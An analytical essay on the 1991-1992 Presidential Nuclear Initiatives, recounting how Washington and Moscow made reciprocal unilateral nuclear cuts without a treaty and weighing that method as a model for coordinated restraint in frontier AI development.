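# Coordinated unilateral restraint without a treaty: the 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives and frontier AI

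## What is coordinated unilateral restraint, and how does it differ from a treaty?

On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take the tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. On 5 October, the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts. Bush added further measures in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, responded a day later. The two sides signed no treaty, agreed on no figures and arranged no inspections. Specialists call these announcements the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, or PNIs.

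In coordinated unilateral restraint, two or more rivals each announce limits on themselves and expect or invite the others to do the same, with no signed agreement. The standard example is the 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs). Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the approach "unilateral-reciprocal". Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, prefers "reciprocal unilateral commitments" and adds that these are politically but not legally binding. A political commitment is a public promise that puts a government's reputation at stake but gives nobody a legal claim. The side that announces restraint first is the first mover, and the side that then decides whether to match it is the responder.

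Most of the 1991 cuts fell on tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield, naval or regional use rather than for striking the rival's homeland, as strategic weapons are. *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (Woolf, 2010) lists mines, artillery shells, bombs and missiles of several ranges among the tactical weapons, and notes that arms control negotiators had paid them less attention than the long-range arsenals. American planners wanted them to offset the Soviet bloc's presumed advantage in conventional forces in Europe. The weapons were also small, widely scattered and easy to move, and no treaty limits them even now.

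Verification means using agreed methods, such as inspections and data exchanges, to check that a promise is kept. States can also watch each other without any agreement, using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means. According to the Congressional Research Service study *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2002), Washington and Moscow relied almost wholly on national technical means in the 1970s. They added on-site inspections, notifications and large exchanges of data only with a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For the PNIs, they went back to relying on national technical means.

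### Four ways for rivals to limit themselves

The Congressional Research Service report *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* sorts past American nuclear reductions into formal treaties, informal but reciprocal understandings, and unilateral adjustments. A useful fourth category is the signed political agreement, which governments often choose when they can't get a treaty.

| Form | Who must consent | Does law bind? | How others check | Time to make | How it ends |
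|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | Both governments, then usually their legislatures | Yes | Agreed inspections and data, plus national technical means | Usually years | Expiry, or formal withdrawal |
| Signed political agreement | Both governments | No | Whatever the text provides | Months or years | One side stops observing it |
| Paired unilateral pledges | Each government, for its own part only | Normally no | National technical means, plus anything a side volunteers | Days or weeks | Either side changes its mind |
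| Lone unilateral step | One government | Normally no | As above, if anyone cares to look | Days or weeks | That government changes its mind |

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, took about 19 years from the first talks to the final cuts. Negotiations ran from 1982 to July 1991, ending two months before Bush's broadcast. The treaty took effect in December 1994, and the parties completed their cuts in December 2001. Its documents run to 290 pages, but the treaty itself fills only 16. Much of the rest is procedure, including 124 definitions, a 70-page protocol on inspections, and rules on matters such as how deep to excavate a missile silo before it counts as destroyed.

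The detail in a treaty tells each side what the other has promised. Without that knowledge, even perfect satellite pictures cannot show whether the other side has kept its word. The 2002 Congressional Research Service study also credits treaties with letting each side predict the other's forces years ahead, and with treating the parties as equals. When Washington announces cuts without regard to what Russia does, some Russians take it as a sign that their arsenal no longer matters.

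Negotiating a treaty takes time, and ratification can then delay or block it. START II, which would have halved the START I limits, took about a year to negotiate, largely because it reused START I's inspection rules. The US Senate approved it in January 1996, three years after the signing. The Russian parliament approved it in April 2000, but on condition that the United States ratify several related agreements. President Clinton never sent those agreements to the Senate because he feared losing the vote, and START II never took effect.

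A signed political agreement does not need legislative approval, but states still have to negotiate its wording, which takes time. For example, thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 after two years of talks, and they deliberately did not make it a treaty. Although it had no legal force, it contained precise commitments, such as giving 21 days' notice of any military exercise involving more than 25,000 troops.

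Paired pledges also do without common wording. According to Corin, Bush told his advisers in early September 1991 to draw up proposals and announced the result three weeks later. American bombers came off alert within days of the speech. Neither legislature voted on the package.

A president can promise arms cuts without a vote in Congress but may still need Congress to fund them. In 1994 the US Defense Department approved reductions that matched START II but could not carry them out because Congress refused to let it spend money on them. When observers suggested during Barack Obama's presidency that the United States might cut its forces without a new treaty, many in Congress objected to losing their say.

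A lone step becomes a paired one when the other side responds with a step of its own. Bush's announcement was a lone step for eight days, until Gorbachev replied. Governments also take many lone steps without seeking a reply. During the Cold War, for example, the United States retired whole classes of nuclear weapon, including its nuclear-armed air-defence missiles, without any public announcement, because they were no longer worth keeping.

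The table's answer is "normally no" because a one-sided declaration can sometimes bind a state in law. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, set out the conditions in *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006). Someone with authority to commit the state must make the declaration publicly, in clear and specific terms, and must show a will to be bound. A head of state has that authority, and a televised statement can bind the state as well as a written one. The state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the declaration itself provided, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. In the leading precedent, from 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

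The PNIs probably fall short of this standard. Bush announced orders to American forces, kept some of the warheads in storage for a future crisis, and did not mention any obligation to Moscow. The Commission also says that doubtful declarations should be interpreted narrowly. Still, whether a pledge is legally binding depends partly on its wording, and a government that wanted to bind itself unilaterally could do so. The principles cover only states, so any legal force a company's public promise has would come from domestic law.

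### Three kinds of first move

A first mover has to decide whether its restraint will depend on what the rival does. It can act regardless and ask for nothing, act and invite the rival to match it, or make its restraint conditional, so that it lapses or never begins unless the rival reciprocates.

Most of Bush's measures were firm orders that he invited the Soviets to match. In his address (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991), he directs the elimination of ground-launched short-range weapons, then says that he has asked the Soviets "to go down this road with us". He withdraws tactical weapons from the fleet and urges Moscow to do the same. He makes some cuts without asking for anything, such as cancelling a new short-range missile for American bombers. According to Koch, only the proposals for dialogue and for a formal agreement required reciprocity. These were an agreement to eliminate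 land-based missiles with several warheads, joint steps to permit limited missile defences, and talks on keeping warheads safe. The US government was ready to carry out the other measures alone.

In his reply, Gorbachev made two conditional offers. The Soviet Union would destroy all its naval tactical weapons, and would move the nuclear weapons of its front-line aircraft into central storage, if the United States did the same. Both were old Soviet proposals. Koch thinks the Soviet leadership probably expected them to fail, and both did.

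Russia has favoured conditional restraint in recent years. In 2019 it promised not to deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, and in August 2025 it declared that promise over. A month later it made another offer, about New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which was due to expire in February 2026. According to Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a Russian news report, Moscow would observe the treaty's limits for another year, but only if Washington did too. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found six months after the treaty expired that the United States had shown no interest and had said it wanted a better agreement that included China.

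A conditional pledge requires more checking than an unconditional one. According to the 2002 Congressional Research Service study, Bush meant to withdraw the American weapons in any case, so evidence of Soviet backsliding should not have changed his plans. He would have liked to know what Moscow was doing, but he did not need to. Under a conditional pledge, each side must keep judging whether the condition still holds, and if the evidence is poor or the wording loose, an honest mistake can end the arrangement.

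### Quick to promise, quick to withdraw

The central trade-off is that a government can make these pledges without negotiating, but can usually withdraw them the same way. Corin points out that either side could have dropped its PNI pledges without even telling the other. The 2002 Congressional Research Service study lists this flexibility as a strength and the "potential for destabilizing reversal" as a weakness. The fear is that one side rearms, the other, with little reliable information, assumes the worst, and both end up in a race. Some analysts reply that if each side made its cuts without regard to the other's forces, an increase by one need not alarm the other. That seems right for weapons neither side wants any more, but it is less reassuring where either would gain from reversing its cuts.

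*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is the fullest recent treatment of the subject. It lists several advantages of unilateral steps, starting with the speed at which states can decide on them and carry them out. Such steps can also avoid long negotiations or unblock stalled ones. Parallel steps suit rivals with dissimilar arsenals because each can tailor its measures to its own circumstances, whereas a treaty would have to find an equivalence. A step that a state takes purely in its own interest may also improve relations.

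They also identify three drawbacks. The rival may not reciprocate, and may dismiss the measures as propaganda. There is typically no agreed verification, so other states must rely on national technical means. However, the state that made the promise can take its own steps to show that it has kept it, which the authors call demonstrative verification. Finally, the flexibility that makes such measures attractive also brings the risk of a sudden reversal of policy. The authors draw on only three historical cases, all American or Soviet, and acknowledge that this limits how far their findings generalise.

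UNIDIR's list of advantages rightly omits larger cuts, which enthusiasts often claim for unilateral restraint. Treaties can make large cuts too. The 1987 missile treaty abolished a whole category of weapon, and START II would have reduced arsenals deeply. Commentators in 1991 praised the PNIs for eliminating whole categories while treaties made marginal cuts, but the 2002 Congressional Research Service study concludes that the scale of the 1991 reductions owed more to the circumstances of the time than to the unilateral method.

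A treaty doesn't guarantee permanence either. New START has expired, and *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described what reportedly followed it as a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. India and Pakistan have each kept a unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing since 1998, through repeated crises and with no treaty between them on the subject. A commitment of either kind lasts while the parties still want what it gives them. A treaty mostly adds warning and friction, because a state that wants to leave must say so and bear the political consequences. A unilateral pledge can also create some friction if the act behind it is hard to undo. Bush's order to destroy the Army's nuclear artillery shells was hard to reverse, unlike his order in the same speech to put the Navy's nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles into storage.

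### Frontier AI and the case for slowing it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, chiefly in the United States and China, do most of this work. Their main material input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity they use to train and run models. Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a model gains most of its general knowledge by learning to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and carry out tasks.

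Some researchers, officials and company executives want this work to go more slowly. They usually argue that developers are better at making models more capable than at ensuring that models do what people intend, and that they need time to close this gap. They also worry about what criminals or hostile governments could do with stronger models, and about how little time institutions have to adapt. Competition makes these problems worse, because a developer that would prefer to be careful may believe that its rivals will not wait. Opponents answer that delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from faster medical research, and that if only the careful developers slow down, less careful ones may take the lead.

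The worry about competition and the objection to slowing down alone both depend on what rivals do, so the 1991 method has some appeal for frontier AI. A treaty that took as long as START I would arrive many generations of models too late. A company could announce tomorrow that it was postponing its next pretraining run and invite its competitors to do the same, and a government could do this for the developers under its control. But either could also resume the work at short notice, in data centres that its rivals have no right to enter.

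## What did Washington and Moscow do in 1991 and 1992?

The American package began over the Labor Day weekend at the start of September 1991, less than two weeks after a coup against Gorbachev failed. Bush discussed nuclear cuts with his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, at the Bush family's summer home in Maine, and Scowcroft suggested giving up every American tactical nuclear weapon except those delivered by aircraft. On 5 September Bush met with the National Security Council, his chief advisers on foreign and military affairs, to discuss the future of the Soviet Union. According to an account by Robert Gates, then Scowcroft's deputy, which Koch quotes, Bush asked whether the armed forces could do anything to save money and to signal that the United States recognised "a new world out there", and he ended by calling for a dramatic set of initiatives. His defence secretary, Dick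 Cheney, had already expressed doubts about going further.

### Three weeks of drafting

Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, passed the job down at once. It reached Brigadier General Gary Curtin, who had represented the Joint Chiefs at the START negotiations until July. Curtin met officers from the four services on the morning of 6 September. At first they wanted to hold weapons back for later trades with Moscow, as treaty negotiators would. Curtin told them that Powell wanted options that the chiefs and Cheney could carry out immediately. Within days the group had a wide-ranging package, though it had spent little time on the package's purpose. Powell surprised the group by endorsing every recommendation. Curtin later called the process "bizarre" for anyone used to arms control.

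The military staff's proposals went straight to Powell and then to Cheney, without the usual clearance from the Pentagon's civilian policy offices. Cheney gave them to a few of his own civilian officials, who accepted most of the package but wanted to keep a significant share of the ground-launched and naval warheads in storage in case the forces needed them again. Cheney settled on a compromise in which the United States would destroy all the ground-launched warheads and about half the naval ones.

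Cheney's civilian staff also added, at a late stage, the explicit challenge to the Soviet Union to do likewise, which made the PNIs a model of reciprocal restraint. The White House and the military had considered only American steps, though they hoped for something comparable from Moscow.

Accounts differ on how much Bush changed the Pentagon's proposals. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, written just after the broadcast, reports that Bush rejected a first plan from Cheney that covered only the Navy's weapons, and that Cheney returned with the broad version on 16 September. Koch, who interviewed participants two decades later, writes that Bush approved the proposals without change. Bush may have rejected an early outline and then accepted the finished package. But Koch also writes that the officers produced a broad package in the first few days, which makes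 an earlier Navy-only plan unlikely. There is no public record of a formal council meeting on the package that could settle the question.

Very few people knew about the initiative before it was announced. The State Department's arms control staff and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate body, took no part in the drafting. CIA experts supplied data on Soviet forces without learning why the Pentagon wanted it. A few days before the announcement, when the substance was already fixed, a small number of diplomats joined to prepare messages to foreign governments. A Pentagon official briefed them in the White House complex to emphasize that it was the White House's initiative.

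### The calls and the broadcast

On the morning of Friday 27 September, American embassies delivered letters from Bush to selected heads of government. Bush then telephoned François Mitterrand, John Major, Gorbachev, Helmut Kohl and Yeltsin, starting shortly after seven. He assured the French and British leaders that the initiative did not affect their own nuclear forces. In his speech that evening he thanked the allies for their "valuable counsel", which they had had only hours to give.

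The call to Gorbachev lasted 28 minutes, and the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991) shows that the two men had settled little beforehand. Gorbachev had read the letter and asked his defence and foreign ministries for a preliminary analysis. He asked whether the United States was acting unilaterally and calling on the Soviet Union to consider steps of its own, and Bush confirmed that it was. Gorbachev replied that so much needed clarifying that he could answer only in principle, but that his answer was positive.

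They then agreed on what Bush would tell the public. Bush proposed to say that Gorbachev had not had time to study the initiative, but that he was "inclined to believe" the response would be positive. On television, Bush said it would "clearly be positive", which was slightly stronger than the wording he had proposed to Gorbachev.

Gorbachev also asked whether Bush was calling on other nuclear powers to join, and Bush answered that this was a matter between the superpowers. When Gorbachev asked about nuclear testing, Bush said that the United States was reluctant. Bush told him that the measures covered nuclear weapons on aircraft carriers but not the submarines that carry long-range missiles. Gorbachev suggested a joint group to settle the remaining questions, and Bush liked the idea. Bush also wanted to speak to Yeltsin but didn't know where he was, and reached Yeltsin about three hours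 later.

Bush spoke at eight that evening, Washington time. His main order was to destroy all American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. The speech gave no numbers for these, but Cheney and Powell did at a press conference the next day. There were about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 warheads for the Lance battlefield missile in Europe, and another 400 shells and Lance warheads in the United States. The Navy would remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based aircraft, and destroy about half of them. Bush kept the air-delivered bombs in Europe, calling them essential to NATO.

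He also made less well remembered changes to strategic forces. All long-range bombers would come off alert, as would the 450 Minuteman II missiles that START already required the United States to retire. He ended work on mobile versions of two intercontinental missiles, the Peacekeeper and a smaller single-warhead design, and on a short-range missile for bombers. The briefing sheets in the Department of Defense's *Reducing the United States Nuclear Arsenal* (1991) give the full cost of these three programmes as about $20 billion, of which the Pentagon had committed some $2.8 billion. None of the three had yet produced a deployed weapon, so cancelling them reduced only future forces.

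Bush then asked Moscow to match some of his own measures, such as removing tactical weapons from ships. His other requests differed because the Soviet forces were different. He also asked the Soviet Union to destroy its nuclear land mines and nuclear air-defence warheads, types of weapon the United States had already given up. Soviet bombers did not routinely stand on alert, so he asked for "a comparable gesture", the return of mobile missiles to their garrisons. He asked the Soviet Union to stop developing intercontinental missiles with more than one warhead.

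The speech also made the three proposals that needed Soviet agreement, which covered warhead safety, limited missile defences and the elimination of land-based missiles with several warheads. American planners thought these missiles dangerous in a crisis because an attacker could destroy all the warheads on one missile with only one or two of its own, which would tempt the missile's owner to fire first.

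On 28 September Cheney signed the orders. Bomber crews taxied their aircraft away from the alert parking areas, and by the end of the day, for the first time in over thirty years, no American bomber was on alert. At the Minuteman II sites, crews removed code units from the launch control centres, which took about an hour at each. Neither step was hard to reverse. Defence officials told the Los Angeles Times that rearming the bombers would take at least several hours, and that bringing ships home to reload nuclear weapons might take three weeks.

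### Gorbachev's answer

Gorbachev had hoped to respond on the Soviet evening news on the day of the call. He couldn't, because Bush spoke in American prime time, which was three in the morning in Moscow. The full Soviet answer took eight days. Meanwhile, Gorbachev called for an end to all nuclear testing. The newspaper *Izvestia* was unimpressed and said he could go further, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Calls for End to All Nuclear Testing*.

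Gorbachev's aides spent two days on the text of the reply, while a group of ministers and generals worked on the measures. The group almost agreed to scrap the Soviet heavy bombers, but the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, was an airman and objected. On 5 October an American team led by Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, arrived in Moscow to explain Bush's initiative and urge a good response. Soviet officials called Bartholomew to the Foreign Ministry and handed him the speech that Gorbachev would give that evening. Gorbachev also went through the measures with Bush by telephone. The transcript of their call became public in 2016, as History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) reported.

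In the speech, whose text Koch reprints, Gorbachev promised to eliminate all nuclear artillery shells, all warheads for tactical missiles and all nuclear mines. He would withdraw air-defence warheads to central bases and destroy some of them. He would also remove tactical weapons from ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, destroying some and storing the rest. The official text included a sentence saying that the two sides could agree on procedures and timing through consultations, but he left it out on television.

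The Soviet tactical cuts were potentially much larger than the American ones. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 7,500 to 15,000 tactical warheads. They expected it to destroy 4,000 to 9,000 of these under the unconditional pledges, compared with about 2,100 ground-launched warheads on the American side, and to move another 1,300 to 2,800 naval warheads into central storage. These ranges are too wide to treat any total as exact.

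On strategic forces, Gorbachev took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert and cancelled a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers, which closely matched programmes Bush had ended. He kept the rail-mobile missiles at their bases and promised not to add to them or modernise them, but made no such promise about the road-mobile ones. He said he would retire three more missile submarines and cut strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 that START allowed. He also declared a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

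Several of these items required little of Gorbachev. Soviet bombers were already off alert. START already required the Soviet Union to retire the submarines, and American officials doubted that it could have sustained 6,000 warheads. An undeclared pause in testing was already in effect. CIA analysts noted in *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991, The Black Vault's copy) that some of the 503 missiles had been out of service before the speech. Bush had similarly padded his list with the Minuteman IIs. In the most important part of the exchange, both governments gave up tactical warheads that no treaty required them to cut.

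### What Washington declined

Bartholomew's team stayed in Moscow for two days of talks with a Soviet delegation led by Deputy Foreign Minister Alexei Obukhov. According to the Soviet notes, *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (Berdennikov, 1991), Bartholomew began by saying that the Americans "would not want to enter negotiations" over each side's unilateral steps and wanted only to understand them better. He and Obukhov confirmed that, once both countries had carried out their pledges, neither would have any nuclear warheads for ground-to-ground missiles below intercontinental range. Bartholomew offered regular information on how and when the United States would destroy its weapons, and expected the same in return.

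The conversation was more difficult on the subject of Gorbachev's two conditional offers. One was to destroy all naval tactical weapons. Bartholomew replied that the United States considered its naval weapons in a global context and thought keeping some of them helped stability. The other was to put the weapons of front-line aircraft in central storage. Bartholomew said the Pentagon would receive this idea "without much joy", though he personally found it intriguing.

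General Ladygin of the Soviet General Staff objected just as firmly to Bush's proposal on multiple-warhead missiles. The Soviet Union had put much of its strength into land-based missiles, while the United States led by two to one in submarine warheads and three to one in bomber warheads. If both sides scrapped only their multiple-warhead land-based missiles, Ladygin said, rough equality in total warheads would become a two-to-one American advantage. Mobile missiles raised the same difficulty. Obukhov observed that submarines and bombers were mobile too, and Bartholomew answered that submarines and bombers were much less vulnerable to terrorists.

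The next day, according to the Soviet *Record of the Main Content of the Consultations* (1991), Stephen Hadley of the Pentagon turned down the test moratorium because the United States wanted a modest testing programme for as long as it had nuclear weapons. He also declined a joint pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. He was more open to ending the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, and promised to look at the idea again. Ladygin said that a revised selection of the 503 missiles would take 60 more warheads off alert than the Soviet Union had first announced.

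Officials in Washington considered some of the Soviet ideas more favorably than these answers suggest. The National Security Council's *Nuclear Initiatives Discussion Paper* (1991), dated 10 October, sets out three options for naval weapons: keep to Bush's plan, accept Gorbachev's, or destroy a larger share. Its drafter dismissed the third as a "niggling response" and asked how the government would defend keeping weapons that Moscow had offered to abolish. Central storage for aircraft weapons seemed workable. A halt to production seemed acceptable if the United States declared it unilaterally and it did not lead into a "verification swamp".

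Little came of this. A draft American statement from later that month, *Nuclear Initiatives*, said that central storage needed more analysis and detailed consultation with allies. NATO did decide at its meeting of 17 and 18 October to cut its stock of air-delivered weapons in Europe, which met part of the Soviet concern without accepting the Soviet proposal. Press reports put the cut at half, from about 1,400 weapons to 700. Washington kept to Cheney's compromise on naval weapons, and Koch found no evidence that it followed up on the halt to production.

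On 29 October Gorbachev gave Bush a paper with a timetable for destroying the warheads, which both speeches had lacked. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev kept the text. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary* (Chernyaev, 1991) gives the target years as 1995 for naval weapons, 1996 for air-defence warheads, 1998 for mines, and 2000 for artillery shells and tactical missile warheads. Removing the weapons from the fleet would take eight or nine months. Gorbachev set these targets for the Soviet side without negotiating them with Bush, and the Soviet government ceased to exist within two months.

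### The second round

Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, and Yeltsin, as president of Russia, took over the main command of the Soviet arsenal. On 28 January 1992, Bush used his State of the Union address to announce further cuts, this time all in strategic weapons. He would stop building B-2 bombers after 20 aircraft, cancel what remained of the small missile programme, buy no more advanced cruise missiles, and end production of the Peacekeeper and of new warheads for submarine missiles. Koch found no special drafting effort behind this list, and most of it seems to have come from preparing the defence budget. The warhead decision formalised an existing halt, since the only plant that made the plutonium parts had stopped work in 1989 after a raid over environmental violations.

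In the same address, Bush made a conditional offer. If the former Soviet republics gave up all their land-based missiles with several warheads, he would scrap the Peacekeepers, leave one warhead on each Minuteman, cut submarine warheads by about a third and convert many of the bombers mainly to conventional use. Ladygin had complained in October that Bush wanted cuts where Moscow was strong but not where Washington was strong. The new offer included cuts to some of the forces where Washington was strong.

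Yeltsin had more warning than Gorbachev, and gave a detailed reply on television the next day. He confirmed that the ground-launched weapons would be eliminated, along with half the air-defence warheads and a third of the naval ones, where Gorbachev had said only "a portion". He also promised to halve Russia's air-launched tactical weapons, on which Gorbachev had offered nothing unless the United States reciprocated. He ended production of two types of heavy bomber and of existing types of long-range cruise missile for aircraft and ships. He said Russia would reach START's limits in three years instead of seven.

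Yeltsin also offered to scrap all of Russia's sea-based long-range nuclear cruise missiles, end patrols by missile submarines and destroy its anti-satellite weapons if the United States did the same. Washington found none of these proposals acceptable. He also suggested a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads on each side, which was lower than the United States would then accept.

### The two packages side by side

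The table sets out what each government announced. "Regardless" means that it did not wait for the other side to act.

| Class | United States, regardless | Soviet Union or Russia, regardless | Proposals to the other side, and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched shells and missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all | Bush asked Moscow to destroy all: matched |
| Air-defence warheads and land mines | None left to cut | Destroy all mines; withdraw air-defence warheads and destroy half | Bush asked Moscow to destroy all: matched on mines, partly on air-defence warheads |
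| Naval tactical weapons | Remove all from ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy about half | Remove all from the same forces; destroy a third | Gorbachev proposed that both destroy all: declined |
| Air-delivered tactical weapons | Cancel a new missile; NATO separately cut its bombs in Europe | Nothing in 1991; halve the stock in 1992 | Gorbachev and Yeltsin proposed central storage on both sides: put off, never accepted |
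| Bomber alert | End it | End it, though bombers were not routinely on alert | Bush asked for mobile missiles to stay in garrison: accepted for rail missiles, unanswered for road missiles |
| Missile alert | Stand down 450 missiles | Stand down 503 missiles | Bush asked for the same step: matched |
| Cancelled or halted programmes | 1991: two mobile missiles and a bomber missile. 1992: small missile; further B-2s, Peacekeepers, advanced cruise missiles and submarine warheads | 1991: small mobile missile, bomber missile and upgrades to rail missiles. 1992: two bombers and existing long-range cruise missiles | Bush asked Moscow to end all new multiple-warhead missile programmes: partly answered. Yeltsin offered to forgo new air-launched cruise missiles if Washington did: declined |
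| Land-based missiles with several warheads | No unconditional elimination | No unconditional elimination | Bush proposed that both eliminate them: unanswered by Gorbachev in his speech, later the core of START II |
| Nuclear tests | Nothing | One-year halt | Gorbachev hoped for a general end to testing: declined |

The two sides' measures nearly match only in the rows on ground-launched weapons and missile alert. In the other rows, they responded to each other with different measures or in different proportions, such as destroying half of the American naval weapons and a third of the Russian ones. Each government fitted its cuts to its own arsenal, and the two did not need to agree that the cuts were equal.

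Each side was free to leave out the weapons it most wanted to keep, and both did. The United States kept its bombs in Europe and a reserve of naval cruise missiles, while the Soviet Union kept its road-mobile missiles free to move. Most of the requests that each side declined or passed over involved these weapons. Neither government traded one such weapon for another, because they could not make one concession depend on another through unilateral pledges.

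### Three weeks and nine years

Bush made his broadcast 22 days after the council meeting of 5 September, and Gorbachev replied eight days later. All four announcements came within five months, whereas the START negotiations had taken about nine years. Peter Grier makes the same comparison in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011) and counts speed as one of the strengths of unilateral cuts.

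This comparison of how long the two methods took is fair, but it favours the PNIs in one respect, because the three weeks cover only the decision and much of the thinking was older. A review of American nuclear war plans, begun in 1989 and complete by April 1991, had already found that the country had far more strategic weapons than it needed. Bush had cancelled the modernisation of ground-launched weapons in Europe in May 1990, and two months later NATO offered to negotiate nuclear artillery away. Powell had proposed scrapping the artillery shells in the spring of 1991, though the service chiefs and Cheney opposed him. Curtin's officers could work in days because they were choosing among ideas that many of them already knew.

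The START treaty and the 1991 pledges also covered different things. START limited missiles, launchers and bombers, and set out how each side would destroy and inspect them, but it did not require anyone to destroy a warhead. According to the Department of Defense papers, the Pentagon reasoned that a warhead is useless without its launcher. Destroying launchers would not work for nuclear artillery, because the same howitzers fire ordinary shells and the Army wanted to keep them. The 1991 pledges therefore had to apply to the warheads themselves, which are small and easy to hide. Negotiators would have needed new inspection rules for them. The Pentagon avoided that work by planning no formal verification for the short-range and naval weapons.

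Neither side was willing to act on land-based missiles with several warheads without negotiating. Bush had first imagined a simple agreement on a timetable, using START's procedures. Ladygin's arithmetic showed that the proposal would have changed the balance between the two arsenals, which explains why Moscow would want more than a timetable. The proposal became START II, which the two governments signed in January 1993, about fifteen months after Bush first raised it. That was quick for a treaty, but it took teams of negotiators on both sides.

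## Why did each side act in 1991, and why did the other follow?

In the spring of 1991 Colin Powell tried and failed to get rid of the Army's nuclear artillery shells. By the end of September Bush had ordered all of them destroyed, and Cheney, who had opposed Powell, had signed the order. The shells had been just as useless in the spring, so their uselessness cannot explain the timing. Bush's reasons for choosing these weapons seem to have been different from his reasons for acting in September.

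### Weapons that had lost their purpose

Powell thought the shells were a waste of money, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Part of the problem was their short range, since Department of Defense fact sheets from September 1991 give the Army's howitzers a maximum range of about 30 kilometres. That was enough to hit a Warsaw Pact army crossing the border between the two Germanys. By 1991 Germany was united and the Pact had dissolved, so a shell fired from an American base there would have landed on allied territory. New conventional weapons, which American forces had just used in the Gulf War, could also destroy many of the same targets with far less damage to the surrounding area.

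The Navy's nuclear weapons made port visits difficult in countries with strong anti-nuclear feeling, such as Japan and New Zealand, and many officers thought the weapons weren't worth the trouble. Scowcroft had wanted to ban ship-launched nuclear cruise missiles since the mid-1980s. Some American officials had also argued that tactical nuclear weapons helped the weaker Soviet fleet more than the American one, because a single nuclear torpedo could cancel out a large conventional advantage. Military leaders had nevertheless kept naval weapons out of arms control talks for years.

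The claim that Bush gave up only what nobody wanted is stronger for the Army's weapons than for the Navy's. According to a 2016 summary by the National Security Archive, a research library of declassified documents, the Joint Chiefs stated several times in their order to carry out Bush's decision that the forces would keep the ability to use the weapons going into storage. They also asked commanders to plan for returning the weapons to sea.

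Allies added to the pressure. In the memoir he later wrote with Bush, Scowcroft gave three reasons for proposing to scrap nearly all the tactical weapons: German opposition to short-range weapons that would explode on German soil, the Navy's difficulties in port, and South Korean requests for a smaller American nuclear presence while Seoul pursued talks with North Korea. Memoirs can make decisions look tidier than they were, but the German part of his account is supported by NATO's offer a year earlier to negotiate nuclear artillery away.

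American intelligence reported in November 1991 that NATO members supported the cuts enthusiastically but also wanted some American nuclear weapons to stay in Europe. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research institute that favours strong nuclear forces, has since criticised the results. It included the PNIs among three case studies of arms control harming extended deterrence, the promise to defend allies with American nuclear weapons.

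### How much money was at stake?

Cheney put the life-cycle savings at $20.2 billion. The Pentagon's fact sheets show that all of it came from strategic programmes and none from tactical weapons: $11.2 billion for 300 mobile launchers for the small intercontinental missile, $6.8 billion for 50 rail launchers for the Peacekeeper, and $2.2 billion for 700 short-range missiles for bombers.

The estimate also overstated the savings, because it included money the Pentagon had already committed. The government could save at most about $17.4 billion, minus the cost of ending the contracts. The Pentagon had asked for only about $550 million for the three programmes together in the budget then before Congress, when the federal deficit was well over $250 billion a year.

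To save money, the Senate had already voted to stop several of the programmes that Bush cancelled. Some of his concessions to Moscow therefore involved weapons he might have lost anyway. The budget is a good explanation for these cancellations and most of what he added in January 1992, but a poor one for the decision to pull nuclear weapons off ships and out of Europe.

### The coup and the fear of losing Gorbachev

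The failed coup of August 1991 explains the timing better. While it lasted, American officials were not sure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Afterwards the Soviet republics began to break away, with nuclear weapons on their territory. The National Security Archive (2021) counts more than 3,000 strategic weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. It adds that tactical weapons were in 14 of the 15 republics, and that American officials did not know this at the time.

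They knew part of it, or soon learned it. In November a memorandum from the Director of Central Intelligence listed 146 storage sites for Soviet tactical warheads. Almost 60 percent were in Russia and most of the others were in Ukraine and Belarus, but there were also sites in Moldova and Georgia.

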